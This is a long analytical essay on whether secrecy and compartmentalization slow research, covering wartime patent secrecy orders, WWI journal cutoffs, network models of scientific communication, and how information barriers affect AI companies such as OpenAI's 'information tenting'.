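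Secret groups seem to find it harder to correct mistakes than to make discoveries. Galison mentions gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from space that American satellites first recorded in 1967 while watching for secret Soviet nuclear tests. The secret programme made the discovery easily, and Los Alamos scientists published it in 1973, after spending some of the intervening years ruling out the Sun and the Earth as sources. Only then could astronomers around the world start trying to explain the bursts, which took them decades more.

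Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which anyone can fix without embarrassing someone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for the sake of money, politics or their reputations. In open science, outsiders can attack a cherished error at conferences and in journals. He argues that in a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight that the stronger side wins.

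The soldiers' wrong cards at Los Alamos were ordinary errors, and a secret group corrected them very well once its members understood the work. Choosing a weapon is different, because careers and contracts depend on it. In *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter on the harms of secrecy, Quist gives the example of the Royal Navy, which secretly chose a system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913. He says secrecy was a major reason the Navy picked the worse system, and that the choice did it serious harm at the Battle of Jutland. Historians have since disputed whether the rejected system was better.

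Galison argues that two American projects, the nuclear-powered aircraft and the X-ray laser, could not have survived open, international review. The X-ray laser was supposed to use the energy of a nuclear explosion to destroy missiles. Teller, its best-known promoter, had spent years warning about secrecy.

Some people with access to the secret work did find problems with the laser. Physicists at Los Alamos, who had the clearances to examine the results from Teller's laboratory at Livermore, concluded that a measuring instrument had exaggerated the laser's brightness. They could do this because the two laboratories were rivals and the secrecy between them was incomplete. Roy Woodruff, who ran the weapons programme at Livermore, thought that Teller was misleading the White House about the laser and drafted letters to correct him, but the laboratory's director refused to send them. Teller's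 letters were secret, so outside physicists couldn't challenge what he had written, and the dispute did not become public until 1987.

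## What do studies find when access to knowledge is restricted?

Teller and the 1970 task force compared bombs with computers, which differ in many ways besides secrecy. Economists have since found cases that allow much fairer comparisons, in which a government order, a war or a licence cut some people off from knowledge but not others like them.

Secrecy can hurt outsiders, who can't build on a result they never see, and also the insiders who hold the secret, who lose outside help and criticism and sometimes the chance to sell what they have made. Most of the studies measure what outsiders lose, because patents and journals leave a record of it, while the Skunk Works is mainly evidence about insiders.

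### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. The office withheld the patent while the order lasted, and before long, inventors who broke an order also risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. By the end of the war the office had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On November 30, 1945, it cancelled nearly all the orders still in force.

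Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to measure how secrecy affected later inventions. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with the rest, because officials had chosen the important ones to keep secret. Secret patents eventually received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year.

Gross compared long and short periods of secrecy. An application from 1940 could be kept secret for five years, while one from 1945 was secret for less than a year. For each filing year, he measured the gap between secret patents and similar ones that officials had considered making secret but did not. He then looked at how that gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter.

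He found a clear change among companies that had no contracts with the government's main wartime research agency. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than similar patents to ever be cited. Their secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely to be cited, as we would expect of important inventions that secrecy had hardly delayed. The difference is 12.9 points, an increase of about 15 percent, since about 86 percent of these companies' patents were eventually cited.

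Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret one. The gap then faded, so inventors seem to have missed one generation of improvements rather than losing the hidden inventions permanently. Long secrecy mainly reduced a patent's chance of getting its first citation or two, and Gross couldn't detect any effect on its chance of getting many.

He found no detectable effect for companies that did have contracts with the agency, or in the full sample. Contractors could sometimes get permission to share a secret invention for further war work, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of the research. That may explain the difference, but the contractors were also a different set of companies and had a guaranteed customer.

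The citations are an imperfect record because the Patent Office began printing them only in February 1947, and its examiners chose most of them at that time. A citation therefore shows that two inventions were related, but not that one inventor had learned from the other. As a check, Gross traced new technical words from patent titles and got a similar result. Words that first appeared in secret patents from 1940 were later used less than other new words, but those from secret patents of 1943 and 1944 were not.

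A harder problem is that an order both kept rivals from reading about the invention and kept its owner from getting a patent. Without a patent, it is more difficult to license an idea or raise money for it. The study can't separate the effects of the two restrictions.

Gross also excluded the Manhattan Project from the results. Most of its patent applications date from 1945 and 1946, the mass cancellation did not cover them, and the typical one waited almost 12 years for approval.

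### What the orders cost the companies

The restrictions also harmed the companies that held the secrets. Gross compared their patenting before and after the war and found that when the government had made a larger share of a company's applications in a field secret, the company was less likely to keep patenting in that field. His estimates imply that a company with secrecy orders on half its wartime applications in a field was about 13 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than a company with orders on almost none. For companies with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the difference was about 33 points. The effect lasted until at least 1960.

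These companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks many did change the direction of their research, because small companies reacted most. If companies had only been keeping their inventions secret, large ones should have reacted most, since they find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from patent titles. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

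This does harm insiders, but the harm probably has little to do with their ability to do research. A small company that can neither patent nor sell its invention has little reason to continue. Companies with war research contracts showed no significant shift, and the Skunk Works was in a similar position, since the CIA and the Air Force paid for its aircraft whether or not anyone else could buy them.

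The orders did keep the inventions out of public view. Gross followed 1,143 new word stems through the text of other patents and the books Google has scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from the rest, but that year their use jumped and stayed high. This is good evidence that engineers weren't openly discussing the hidden inventions. It doesn't show what foreign spies had learned, since they wouldn't have published it.

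### A neighbour disappears

The US government still issues secrecy orders, now under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. They wanted to compare secrecy with openness rather than different lengths of secrecy, but nobody can cite a patent while it is secret.

The researchers solved this by counting new citations to the earlier public patents that an invention built on. Suppose invention B builds on patent A. If B is public, other inventors may see it and develop the same ideas further, and some of them will cite A. There is less to draw people to A if the government hides B.

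One study compared 505 patents, each of which had a follow-up that spent at least three years under a secrecy order, with 1,244 patents whose follow-ups were public. The two groups matched by technical class and year, and had received exactly the same number of citations before the secrecy began. While the orders were in force, the patents with secret follow-ups received an average of 2.33 citations, compared with 3.72 for those with public follow-ups.

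De Rassenfosse and colleagues put the loss of citations at about 40 percent. After adjusting for other differences, they estimate an average loss of 1.35 citations per patent and divide this by the average for affected and unaffected patents together. Dividing it by the unaffected patents' average of 3.72 gives 36 percent, and a statistical model designed for counts gives 29 percent, so about a third is a safer figure. The gap remained five years after the secrecy ended.

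The researchers found no effect from secrecy orders that lasted less than a year. This is a useful check, because the Patent Office took about two years to approve and publish an ordinary patent, so orders that short should have made no difference.

As in the wartime study, people close to the secret work were less affected. Defence research contractors made about 0.6 fewer citations to each affected patent, from an average of 2.2, while everyone else made 0.9 fewer, from an average of 1.26. Citations by inventors within 500 kilometres did not drop significantly, but there was a large drop among those more than 1,000 kilometres away. Perhaps people nearby already knew the field and each other, and didn't need the patent document.

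The government chose which inventions to hide, so hidden and public follow-ups may have differed in ways that matching didn't catch. A missing citation also doesn't necessarily mean a missing invention, because an engineer who never heard of B may have invented something else that year. De Rassenfosse and colleagues excluded citations by a patent's own owner, so their estimate covers only outsiders. They also warn that the estimate may not apply to companies that choose secrecy themselves.

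A change in US patent law provides evidence on the effects of reducing secrecy. Before November 2000, patent applications could stay secret until the patent office approved them, which took about three and a half years. A new law required publication after 18 months. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) estimates that this shortened secrecy by about two years on average. Patenting and research spending rose, according to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*, an article on the same research, although 26 Nobel laureates had told the Senate that earlier publication would stifle invention. Unlike a secrecy order, the law left inventors' patent rights in place, so the result can't be due to withheld rights.

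### When the German journals stopped arriving

The First World War offers some evidence on how a closed team would do if everyone else were closed too, a question the F-117 case left open. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied how the war split Western science into two camps, one around Britain, France and later the United States, and the other around Germany and Austria-Hungary.

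A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the First World War and about 500 days by 1917, according to the arrival dates librarians stamped on it. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, scientists on the winning side boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

Scientists probably stopped citing the enemy's new papers because they hadn't seen them, rather than out of patriotism, since they went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers much as before.

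To test whether this harmed their work, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on the enemy's best research with fields that had not. American biochemists had relied heavily on Germany. Before the war, about 32 percent of their citations to top research were to work from the enemy camp, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914 the biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if they had depended on foreign research as little as the biologists did. Scientists who depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and the harm was greatest for the most productive scientists.

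War disrupts science in many ways, so the researchers allowed for differences between years, fields and camps. The result held when they left out chemists, who did much of the weapons work. But scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have published less, with a drop about half as large as that among scientists who had relied on enemy research. When the researchers defined top research as the most-cited 1 percent of papers, the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable. A gap that large would appear about 14 percent of the time even if losing enemy research did no more harm than relying on friendly countries. The evidence is somewhat stronger with a broader definition of top research.

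This loss differs from the one patent secrecy causes. The biochemists suffered because they couldn't read other people's new work, but the Skunk Works always could.

### Free mice

Restrictions can also matter when nothing is secret. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice, known as Cre-lox and Onco. Scientists had published articles describing the mice, but DuPont restricted use of the mice and claimed rights over later discoveries. In the late 1990s, it reached agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, that let academics use the mice without paying royalties or giving DuPont rights over later discoveries.

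*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to more than 2,000 articles that each introduced an engineered mouse. About a tenth of the articles described mice covered by the agreements. Citations to these articles rose significantly compared with citations to the others, which described mice made by methods that DuPont didn't control.

Most of the new citations came from researchers or institutions that had never worked with that mouse before. Their papers appeared in a wider range of journals and used keywords nobody had previously connected with the mouse. This is good evidence for Quist's point that useful ideas often come from unexpected fields.

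In the final version of their study, published in 2016, Murray and colleagues found no decline in the creation of new mice after access became easier, even though scientists could profit less from them.

The main difficulty in applying this to secrecy is that scientists knew the mice existed and lacked only permission and affordable access. Secrecy might do more damage, because people can't ask for access to something they have never heard of.

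### A contest with and without secrets

These results all favour openness, but they mostly concern finished work. If people share unfinished work, they may all copy an early success and stop looking for something better.

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* by running a programming contest on a computational biology problem, with 733 people divided into matched groups. In one arrangement, contestants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, while in another all solutions stayed secret until the end.

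More people took part under secrecy, and they worked harder, presumably because rivals couldn't copy them. They also tried a wider variety of methods. But the open groups produced better solutions on average, with less effort, because people quickly moved to the methods that worked best.

So openness produced better solutions, while secrecy produced a wider variety of them. The contest lasted only about two weeks and a computer could score every solution, so contestants who copied the leader could be fairly sure that the leader's method was good. In research that takes years, the method that looks best early on may turn out to be a dead end, and variety may be worth more.

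### Four researchers and a new method

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), philosopher of science Kevin Zollman used a mathematical model to show how too much communication could lead a whole community to the wrong answer. The following version of the model uses invented numbers.

Four researchers know an old method that works 50 percent of the time. A new method works either 60 or 40 percent of the time, and they don't know which. Each starts out 60 percent confident that the new method is better. They try it as long as they are more than 50 percent confident. If their confidence falls below that, they go back to the old method, which teaches them nothing about the new one.

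They use odds to update their confidence. Being 60 percent confident means odds of 1.5 to 1. A success is 1.5 times as likely if the new method is good (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5.

Suppose the new method is better, but the first results are unlucky. Four researchers each try it four times, and together they get seven successes and nine failures. If they share all their results, each ends up with odds of 1.5 × 1.5⁷ ÷ 1.5⁹, or about 0.67 to 1, that the method is better, which is 40 percent confidence. They all give up on it, and since nobody tries it again, nobody discovers the mistake.

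Now suppose they sit in a circle and each hears only from the two people beside them.

| Researcher | Successes in four tries | Confidence if everyone shares | Confidence in the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 40% | 60% |
| Ben | 2 | 40% | 60% |
| Cara | 1 | 40% | 23% |
| Dan | 1 | 40% | 40% |

Ann doesn't hear about Cara's failures, and Ben doesn't hear about Dan's, so both keep trying. Their later results will probably be better, and they can then persuade Cara and Dan, who sit next to them, to try again.

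When all four people share everything, the chance that they all give up after the first round is about 14 percent, compared with less than 6 percent in the circle. But when luck is normal, people in the circle gain confidence more slowly. With ten successes in 16 tries, four people who share everything become 88 percent confident, while someone in the circle who hears of seven successes in 12 reaches only 77 percent.

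Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), gives a possible real case. In 1954 a researcher examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. After that, most doctors didn't consider bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that bacteria do cause them. If fewer people had heard of the 1954 study, someone might have kept looking.

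The same paper shows that stubbornness can also keep several ideas alive, even when researchers share all their results. If researchers start with strong opinions, a few bad results won't make all of them abandon an idea. Combining stubbornness with poor communication works badly, because researchers then hold on to bad ideas for too long.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a similar trade-off in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They simulated 100 problem-solvers who each copied a neighbour with a better solution or, if there wasn't one, tried a small change of their own. On hard problems, well-connected groups improved faster at first, but everyone soon copied the same decent solution and stopped improving, so poorly connected groups did better in the end. On easy problems, where any series of improvements leads to the best answer, poor connections only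 slowed groups down.

### How far to trust the models

The benefit of poor communication depends heavily on how many times each researcher tries the new method. In the four-researcher example, if each tries it 40 times instead of four, the chance that all of them wrongly give up after sharing everything falls below 1 percent. There are then almost no mistakes for the circle to prevent, but it is still slower.

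Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran Zollman's model under a much wider range of conditions for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limited communication helped only when the problem was difficult, meaning there were few researchers, small experiments and little difference between the methods. In other conditions, more communication was at least as good. They were cautious about giving real scientists advice based on the model.

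People also behave differently from simulated problem-solvers. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a hidden landscape for the highest-scoring spot. Groups in which information spread quickly did better, even though Mason and Watts had chosen a landscape with a hard-to-find peak, which should have favoured slow communication.

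Timing may matter more than the number of connections. Ethan Bernstein, who had put up the curtains in the phone factory, ran a 2018 experiment with Jesse Shore and Lazer in which groups of three people looked for the shortest route through a set of points. In some groups, members saw each other's answers all the time, in others never, and in others only every few rounds. Groups that shared constantly had better average answers than groups that never shared, but found the best route less often. Groups that shared every few rounds did well on both measures.

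In all these models and experiments, people work separately on the same problem, and the benefit comes from the different solutions they produce. But compartmentalized groups usually work on different parts of one problem. Separating the A-12's welders from the people who washed the panels, for example, would not have produced a second wing design.

The contest between Lockheed and Northrop fits the models much better, because the two companies worked on the same problem separately. If they had shared everything in 1975, both might have settled on facets, and nobody might have kept working on the curves that the B-2 later used. This supports letting rival teams work apart for a while, but commercial competition can keep them apart without government secrecy.

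### What the insiders lost

Companies apparently kept building on their own inventions even when they weren't allowed to show them to anyone else. When Gross counted only the citations that companies made to their own earlier patents, long secrecy made no detectable difference. But the average patent in his data received only 0.27 citations from its own company, so a small effect would have been hard to see.

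His war contractors are the closest match to Lockheed in any of these studies. They had a government customer and could share some secrets with other people doing war work, and secrecy caused no measurable drop in citations to their patents. This fits the Skunk Works record, though citations can't show whether secrecy made the contractors' engineers work faster or slower.

None of these studies compares the schedules of similar teams working in secret and in the open. The curtain experiment directly measured the output of the workers behind the curtain, but they were assembly-line workers given privacy from their managers.

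The losses of 15 percent for the wartime patents and a third for the later ones fell on people other than Johnson. They therefore don't show that he would have finished the U-2 that much sooner in the open, and his schedule is no reason to dismiss them.

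## How does exploratory machine learning research differ from building an aircraft?

In exploratory research, people don't know which question will turn out to be useful or what form the answer will take. This makes a need-to-know rule harder to apply than on an aircraft project with fixed targets for speed, altitude and range.

Building aircraft and developing AI both involve engineering and exploration. The A-12 needed a good deal of invention, and much of the work at an AI company has a fixed target.

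### Three AI tasks

A language model contains billions of numbers called parameters. During training, many processors adjust them to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection.

In a planned training run, the team has already chosen the method, the size of the model and the training text, and must then keep the processors busy for weeks. Foreman (2026) teaches this as engineering in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a course at Argonne National Laboratory. Half the course covers using computing time well, and the other half covers keeping crashes from wasting it. Writing faster code for a particular chip is similar, since the engineer can check that the program gives the same answer in less time.

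Improving a known method is less predictable. A researcher might change the mixture of training text, train a small model on it and see whether its scores go up. Building the software that filters the text is engineering, but nobody can be sure beforehand which text will help.

Looking for a new method is exploratory research. In 2017, for example, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They were working on translation and did not set out to build a chatbot.

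The table gives a rough comparison of these tasks with the A-12.

| | A-12 | Planned training run | Improving a known method | Looking for a new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed speed, height and range | Fixed size and target scores | A better score on a known test | May change along the way |
| Theory | Strong, with gaps | Good overall forecasts | Weak | Very weak |
| Parts | Mostly known | Known | Known, but they interact | Unknown |
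| Failure | Often visible | Sometimes hidden | Easy to confuse with chance | Hard to tell from a bad test |
| Customer | The CIA | Users of the model | Colleagues who train models | Unknown |
| End | The plane meets its targets | The training text runs out | Gains no longer justify the cost | No natural end |

The A-12 falls between a planned training run and an attempt to improve a known method. Its target was fixed, but Lockheed had to discover a good deal about how to meet it. The U-2, with its borrowed fighter parts and sailplane wings, is closer to the planned run.

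### What theory can predict

For a known method, AI developers can forecast results fairly well. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On average, ten times as much computing power multiplied a model's odds of answering a test question correctly by about 2.2. If a model scored 50 percent, we would expect a similar one with ten times the computing power to score about 69 percent.

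Even these forecasts can be wrong. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a formula for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text, and it favoured larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase both at the same rate, which is now known as Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies attributed the earlier error partly to the small size of the models OpenAI had tested.

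Theory is even less help in choosing training text. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Scientific papers can make small models worse, perhaps because they are so specialised, even though they look like excellent training text. Published research had recommended that code make up a quarter of the text. When the team tried this, SmolLM3's scores on English tests fell significantly, so they cut the share to 10 percent.

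Lockheed's engineers ran into surprises too, as with the A-12's engine inlet, but they knew where the shock wave had to be and could measure whether it was there. Someone looking for a better way to train a model may not know what to measure.

### How the work divides into parts

Johnson could give the wing to one group and the landing gear to another. The parts affected each other, but engineers understood many of the effects in advance. They knew, for example, that a heavier camera would lower the altitude the plane could reach.

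The parts of a training method can interact in ways that people discover only by trying them together. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much several well-known improvements helped small models. The separate efficiency gains multiplied to 21.7, but all the improvements together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. A team that tests its improvement alone may therefore badly overestimate what it will add to the company's next model.

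Not every researcher needs to know everything. A company could let each team hand over working code and have a central group test the combinations. If two improvements worked poorly together, the central group would find out, but somebody would still have to understand both to learn why.

### How people notice a failure

A broken aircraft part is sometimes easy to see, but a model can improve every day and still be much worse than it should be. Two days into SmolLM3's main training run, nothing in the logs looked wrong. After about 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens (pieces of text), the team noticed that the model was doing worse than a smaller one had at the same stage.

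The team had already tested almost every other change, so they suspected the software that split the model between processors. It was giving both halves the same random starting numbers when they should have been different. The team found and fixed the fault within a day, then restarted the run from the beginning. They caught it because they had kept the smaller model's scores and could compare the two models.

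A researcher looking for a new method has no earlier version to compare with. If a new idea does badly, the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or the test may be too small. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as a transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Someone who ran only the easy test would have seen a useful improvement but greatly underestimated it.

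### Customers and endings

The CIA told Johnson what it wanted, paid him and could judge whether he had delivered it. Finished AI models also have customers who notice problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from April 2026 and the weeks before to three separate changes in the company's products.

A new training method usually has no outside customer. Its first users will be other researchers, often at the same company, who can't ask for an idea nobody has had yet. Johnson's secrecy didn't cut him off from his customer, but a strict need-to-know rule at an AI company can keep a discovery from the only people who could use it.

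It is also harder to know when to stop exploratory research. Johnson gave up on Suntan, the hydrogen aircraft, because he could calculate that it would never fly far enough. SmolLM3's training ended when the model had processed the planned text. But a year of failed experiments doesn't show that a better method is impossible, and a colleague in another building may already know what the researchers are missing.

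### A secret that fits in a sentence

Someone who saw an A-12 take off could not have built one without the drawings, the titanium, the special fuel and people who knew how to keep the metal from cracking.

Under Chinchilla scaling, developers with more computing power increase the size of the model and the amount of training text at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this made training about 3.7 times as efficient for the large models of 2023, assuming that developers had been following the earlier formula. DeepMind published the rule, but it is short enough that one employee could have revealed it in conversation if the company had kept it secret.

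Some algorithmic insights are longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a complete training system can take tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise. The same insight may also exist in code, in a document and in several people's heads, so securing one copy doesn't protect the others.

When employees change jobs, their old company can demand its files back, but it can't make them forget its ideas. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), staff move between AI companies constantly, which also interrupts research. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, describes several recent legal disputes in which companies accused departing employees of taking secrets to a competitor. Some knowledge spreads even when nobody changes jobs. In the online essay *How useful is the information you get from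 working inside an AI company?*, the writer mentions hearing good gossip about one AI company from friends at another.

Compartmentalization limits what a departing researcher can reveal, but it also blocks the conversations that would help colleagues most. The secrets that are quickest to explain are the easiest to leak and also the easiest for colleagues to use in their own work.

### How long the secret lasts

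Rivals may also find the same idea themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some discoveries give a company an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years.

Researchers have better figures for how quickly rivals match a model's abilities than for how quickly they rediscover its secrets. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best models anyone could download were about three months behind the best closed ones. It put the average gap at four months for early 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity.

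A rival can catch up without learning the secret, for example by training its own model on the answers of a better one. Fast Company Middle East reports that somebody allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to work out what made it so good. The original company would keep its secret but lose much of its lead. Security rules that delay the company's own research by two months would use up half of a four-month lead.

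The value of the secrets is uncertain too. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models, so company secrets can explain fairly little of it. Secrets may matter more for small, cheap models, where some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others. But efficiency varied enormously even among models from the same company, so some teams may not know their company's best tricks, or the tricks may not suit every model.

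Gundlach and colleagues give more weight to ideas, but mostly to two, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. They attribute 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023 to these two, counting each doubling equally. The exact share is doubtful because they extrapolated from very small models. Researchers had published both ideas, so companies could use them without having to discover them.

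If most progress comes from a few big ideas, the average delay is a poor measure of the harm secrecy does. A rule that slows a hundred small improvements by a week each may matter little, but a rule that prevents a single conversation could keep the company from finding an idea as important as the transformer, and nobody would notice the loss because the idea would never appear.

### Two halves of an explanation

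Secrecy can be expensive when something goes wrong. In a hypothetical example, a company is training a model on 1,000 processors that cost $2 an hour each, or $48,000 a day in total. After a week, the model's error rate starts jumping up and down.

Since the last successful run, the data team has added some very long code files. The systems team has changed the program that feeds text to the model. The old program mixed pieces from many documents, but the new one reads each document straight through. Training updates the model's parameters after each batch of text, and now one bad file can fill a whole batch.

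| | Old program, which mixes documents | New program, which reads straight through |
|---|---|---|
| Short files | Works | Works |
| Long files | Works | Fails |

Hugging Face had a similar problem with SmolLM3, and its team recognised it from a bug they had seen years earlier.

If the two teams can talk, they compare their recent changes over lunch, see the connection and confirm it with a half-day test. The failure delays the work by about a day, at a cost of $48,000.

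If secrecy rules separate the two teams, the data team can test its long files only with the old program, and the systems team can test its new program only with ordinary short files. All their tests succeed, so after three days each team reports that its work is fine. They then exchange written questions through a security office, which takes a week. By then the failure has delayed the work by ten days, at a cost of $480,000. The answers may not help, because the systems team might write only that its new program is faster, having no reason to mention the order in which the program reads documents.

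A person cleared for both sides can reduce this cost. She reads both lists of changes and may see the problem as quickly as the teams would have at lunch. If she doesn't, she can still test the whole system. If the teams have made 32 changes between them, she undoes 16 and runs the model again. If the jumping stops, at least one of the two changes responsible is among those 16. If it continues, she looks among the other 16. Each test halves the number of changes left to check, so five tests are enough to find one of the two, and undoing either one solves the problem. At half a day per test, that takes two and a half days and costs $120,000.

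A manager could even do this without learning any secrets, by numbering the changes and telling the teams which numbers to undo. A company that does this during a planned training run may be able to keep its teams' work secret from one another and lose only a few days. But this approach depends on having an earlier version that worked and a clear sign of failure, and someone looking for a new method often has neither.

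Real failures can also be harder to recognise. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on an OpenAI podcast, describes several seemingly unrelated problems during that model's training. The engineers voted on possible causes, and the right one got the fewest votes. It was a fault in how a widely used public software library added up numbers, and fixing it solved the other problems too. If teams in separate compartments had each seen only one of these problems, they might have spent weeks looking for different bugs.

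Anthropic had a barrier of this kind in August and September 2025, when three bugs made its Claude models give worse answers. The barrier protected customers' privacy, not research secrets. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, including some they needed to reproduce the bugs. The first bug appeared on August 5 and affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model. At its worst, on August 31, it affected 16 percent, and the company began to deploy a fix on September 4. The privacy rules only partly explain the delay, because Anthropic's own quality tests had also missed the problem and the three bugs produced different symptoms in different places.

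A person cleared for two compartments is also a security risk, because she can reveal the secrets of both. At the highest of RAND's five security levels, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so the easiest remedy, clearing one person for both, is unavailable where the separation is strictest.

### Compartments and AI agents

AI agents, models that can write code and run experiments on their own, do a growing share of AI research. They could either reduce or increase how much compartments hinder that research.

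An agent could take the place of the person cleared for both sides. A company could run it on an isolated computer, let it read both teams' files and delete its working memory afterwards. Unlike a human researcher, it would not later take what it had read to a competitor. For the failed training run, the agent could do all five tests and report only that the data team should undo change number 7. A security officer could check that one line before releasing it.

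Agents also let a company do more research with fewer people, which would limit leaks as Johnson's small teams did. But someone who steals access to an agent that can read everything gets everything at once. RAND's fourth security level bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. A large AI company can run its own models inside each compartment, but a smaller one that rents its assistant from a competitor might have to work without one.

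Splitting the facts among several agents may work badly. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses a test that psychologists developed for groups of people. Each agent receives some facts that all the agents have and some that only it has. No agent can find the right answer alone, but the group can if its members share what they know. A single agent that receives all the facts can solve the same problem.

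*Consilience* (2026) summarises results from HiddenBench, a set of 65 such problems by Li, Naito and Shirado. Across 15 models, groups repeatedly settled on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them to find the right one. Larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at sharing information, and *Consilience* warns that adding agents or rounds of discussion doesn't guarantee an improvement.

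The agents in these tests were free to talk, so the results don't measure the harm from blocking communication. They could even be evidence that the harm is small, since agents that share information badly lose less when they can't share it. But compartments also create the need to share, by dividing facts that one agent could have used together. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cooperate better.

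*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions for AI policy, includes the cost of protecting algorithmic secrets as an open question. A good experiment would give similar groups of agents the same research problem, with and without compartments, and compare the results. This would be far easier than building the U-2 twice, because a company can rerun the same agents from the same starting point.

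Agents probably help least with exploratory research. An agent that has read everything might notice that one team's idea solves another team's problem. But it has to tell the second team to be useful, and if the idea fits in a sentence, explaining how to use it reveals the idea.

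## What has secrecy done to research inside AI companies?

AI companies keep secrets from their rivals and increasingly from their own employees. Hardly anyone has measured how this affects their research. The evidence is mostly interviews with unnamed staff and comparisons of which company has the best model at a given moment.

### Strawberry

In 2024 OpenAI was developing o1, codenamed Strawberry, a model that reasons through a problem at length before it answers. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had put the project under a system called "information tenting." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, this system gives employees access to a project only if they are cleared for that specific project. McKay adds in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only people cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in shared parts of the office.

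"You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the barriers made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development, but gives no figures.

An all-or-nothing rule for access to secrets causes problems even for the security staff. Suppose a project has ten secrets, and 20 engineers elsewhere in the company each need to know one of them. Under this rule, a manager can either keep the engineers out and lose their help, or let them in and have 20 more people who could leak all ten secrets. If he could tell each engineer only the secret she needs, she could do her job and would have only that secret to leak.

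OpenAI seems to have moved in this direction. The same person told the Financial Times that more people were now being "read in" on the things they needed without learning about others. This loosened the rules for engineers who got access, but it is also closer to compartmentalization than a single tent was, because more people now know one part of a project and not the rest.

The first version of the rule looked more like Johnson's arrangement, with a group of insiders and everyone else in the company shut out. But most of Lockheed was building other aircraft and could manage without knowing about the U-2. Many of the people shut out of Strawberry were also working on language models, and OpenAI's later models used the same kind of reasoning.

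OpenAI had good reasons to worry about open discussion. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where its employees talked about their work, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. McKay dates the new rules to the summer of 2024 and says the company sped them up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival to o1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. Tenting does little to prevent that, since a distiller needs only the answers any customer can get. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was investing in security generally and not responding to one incident.

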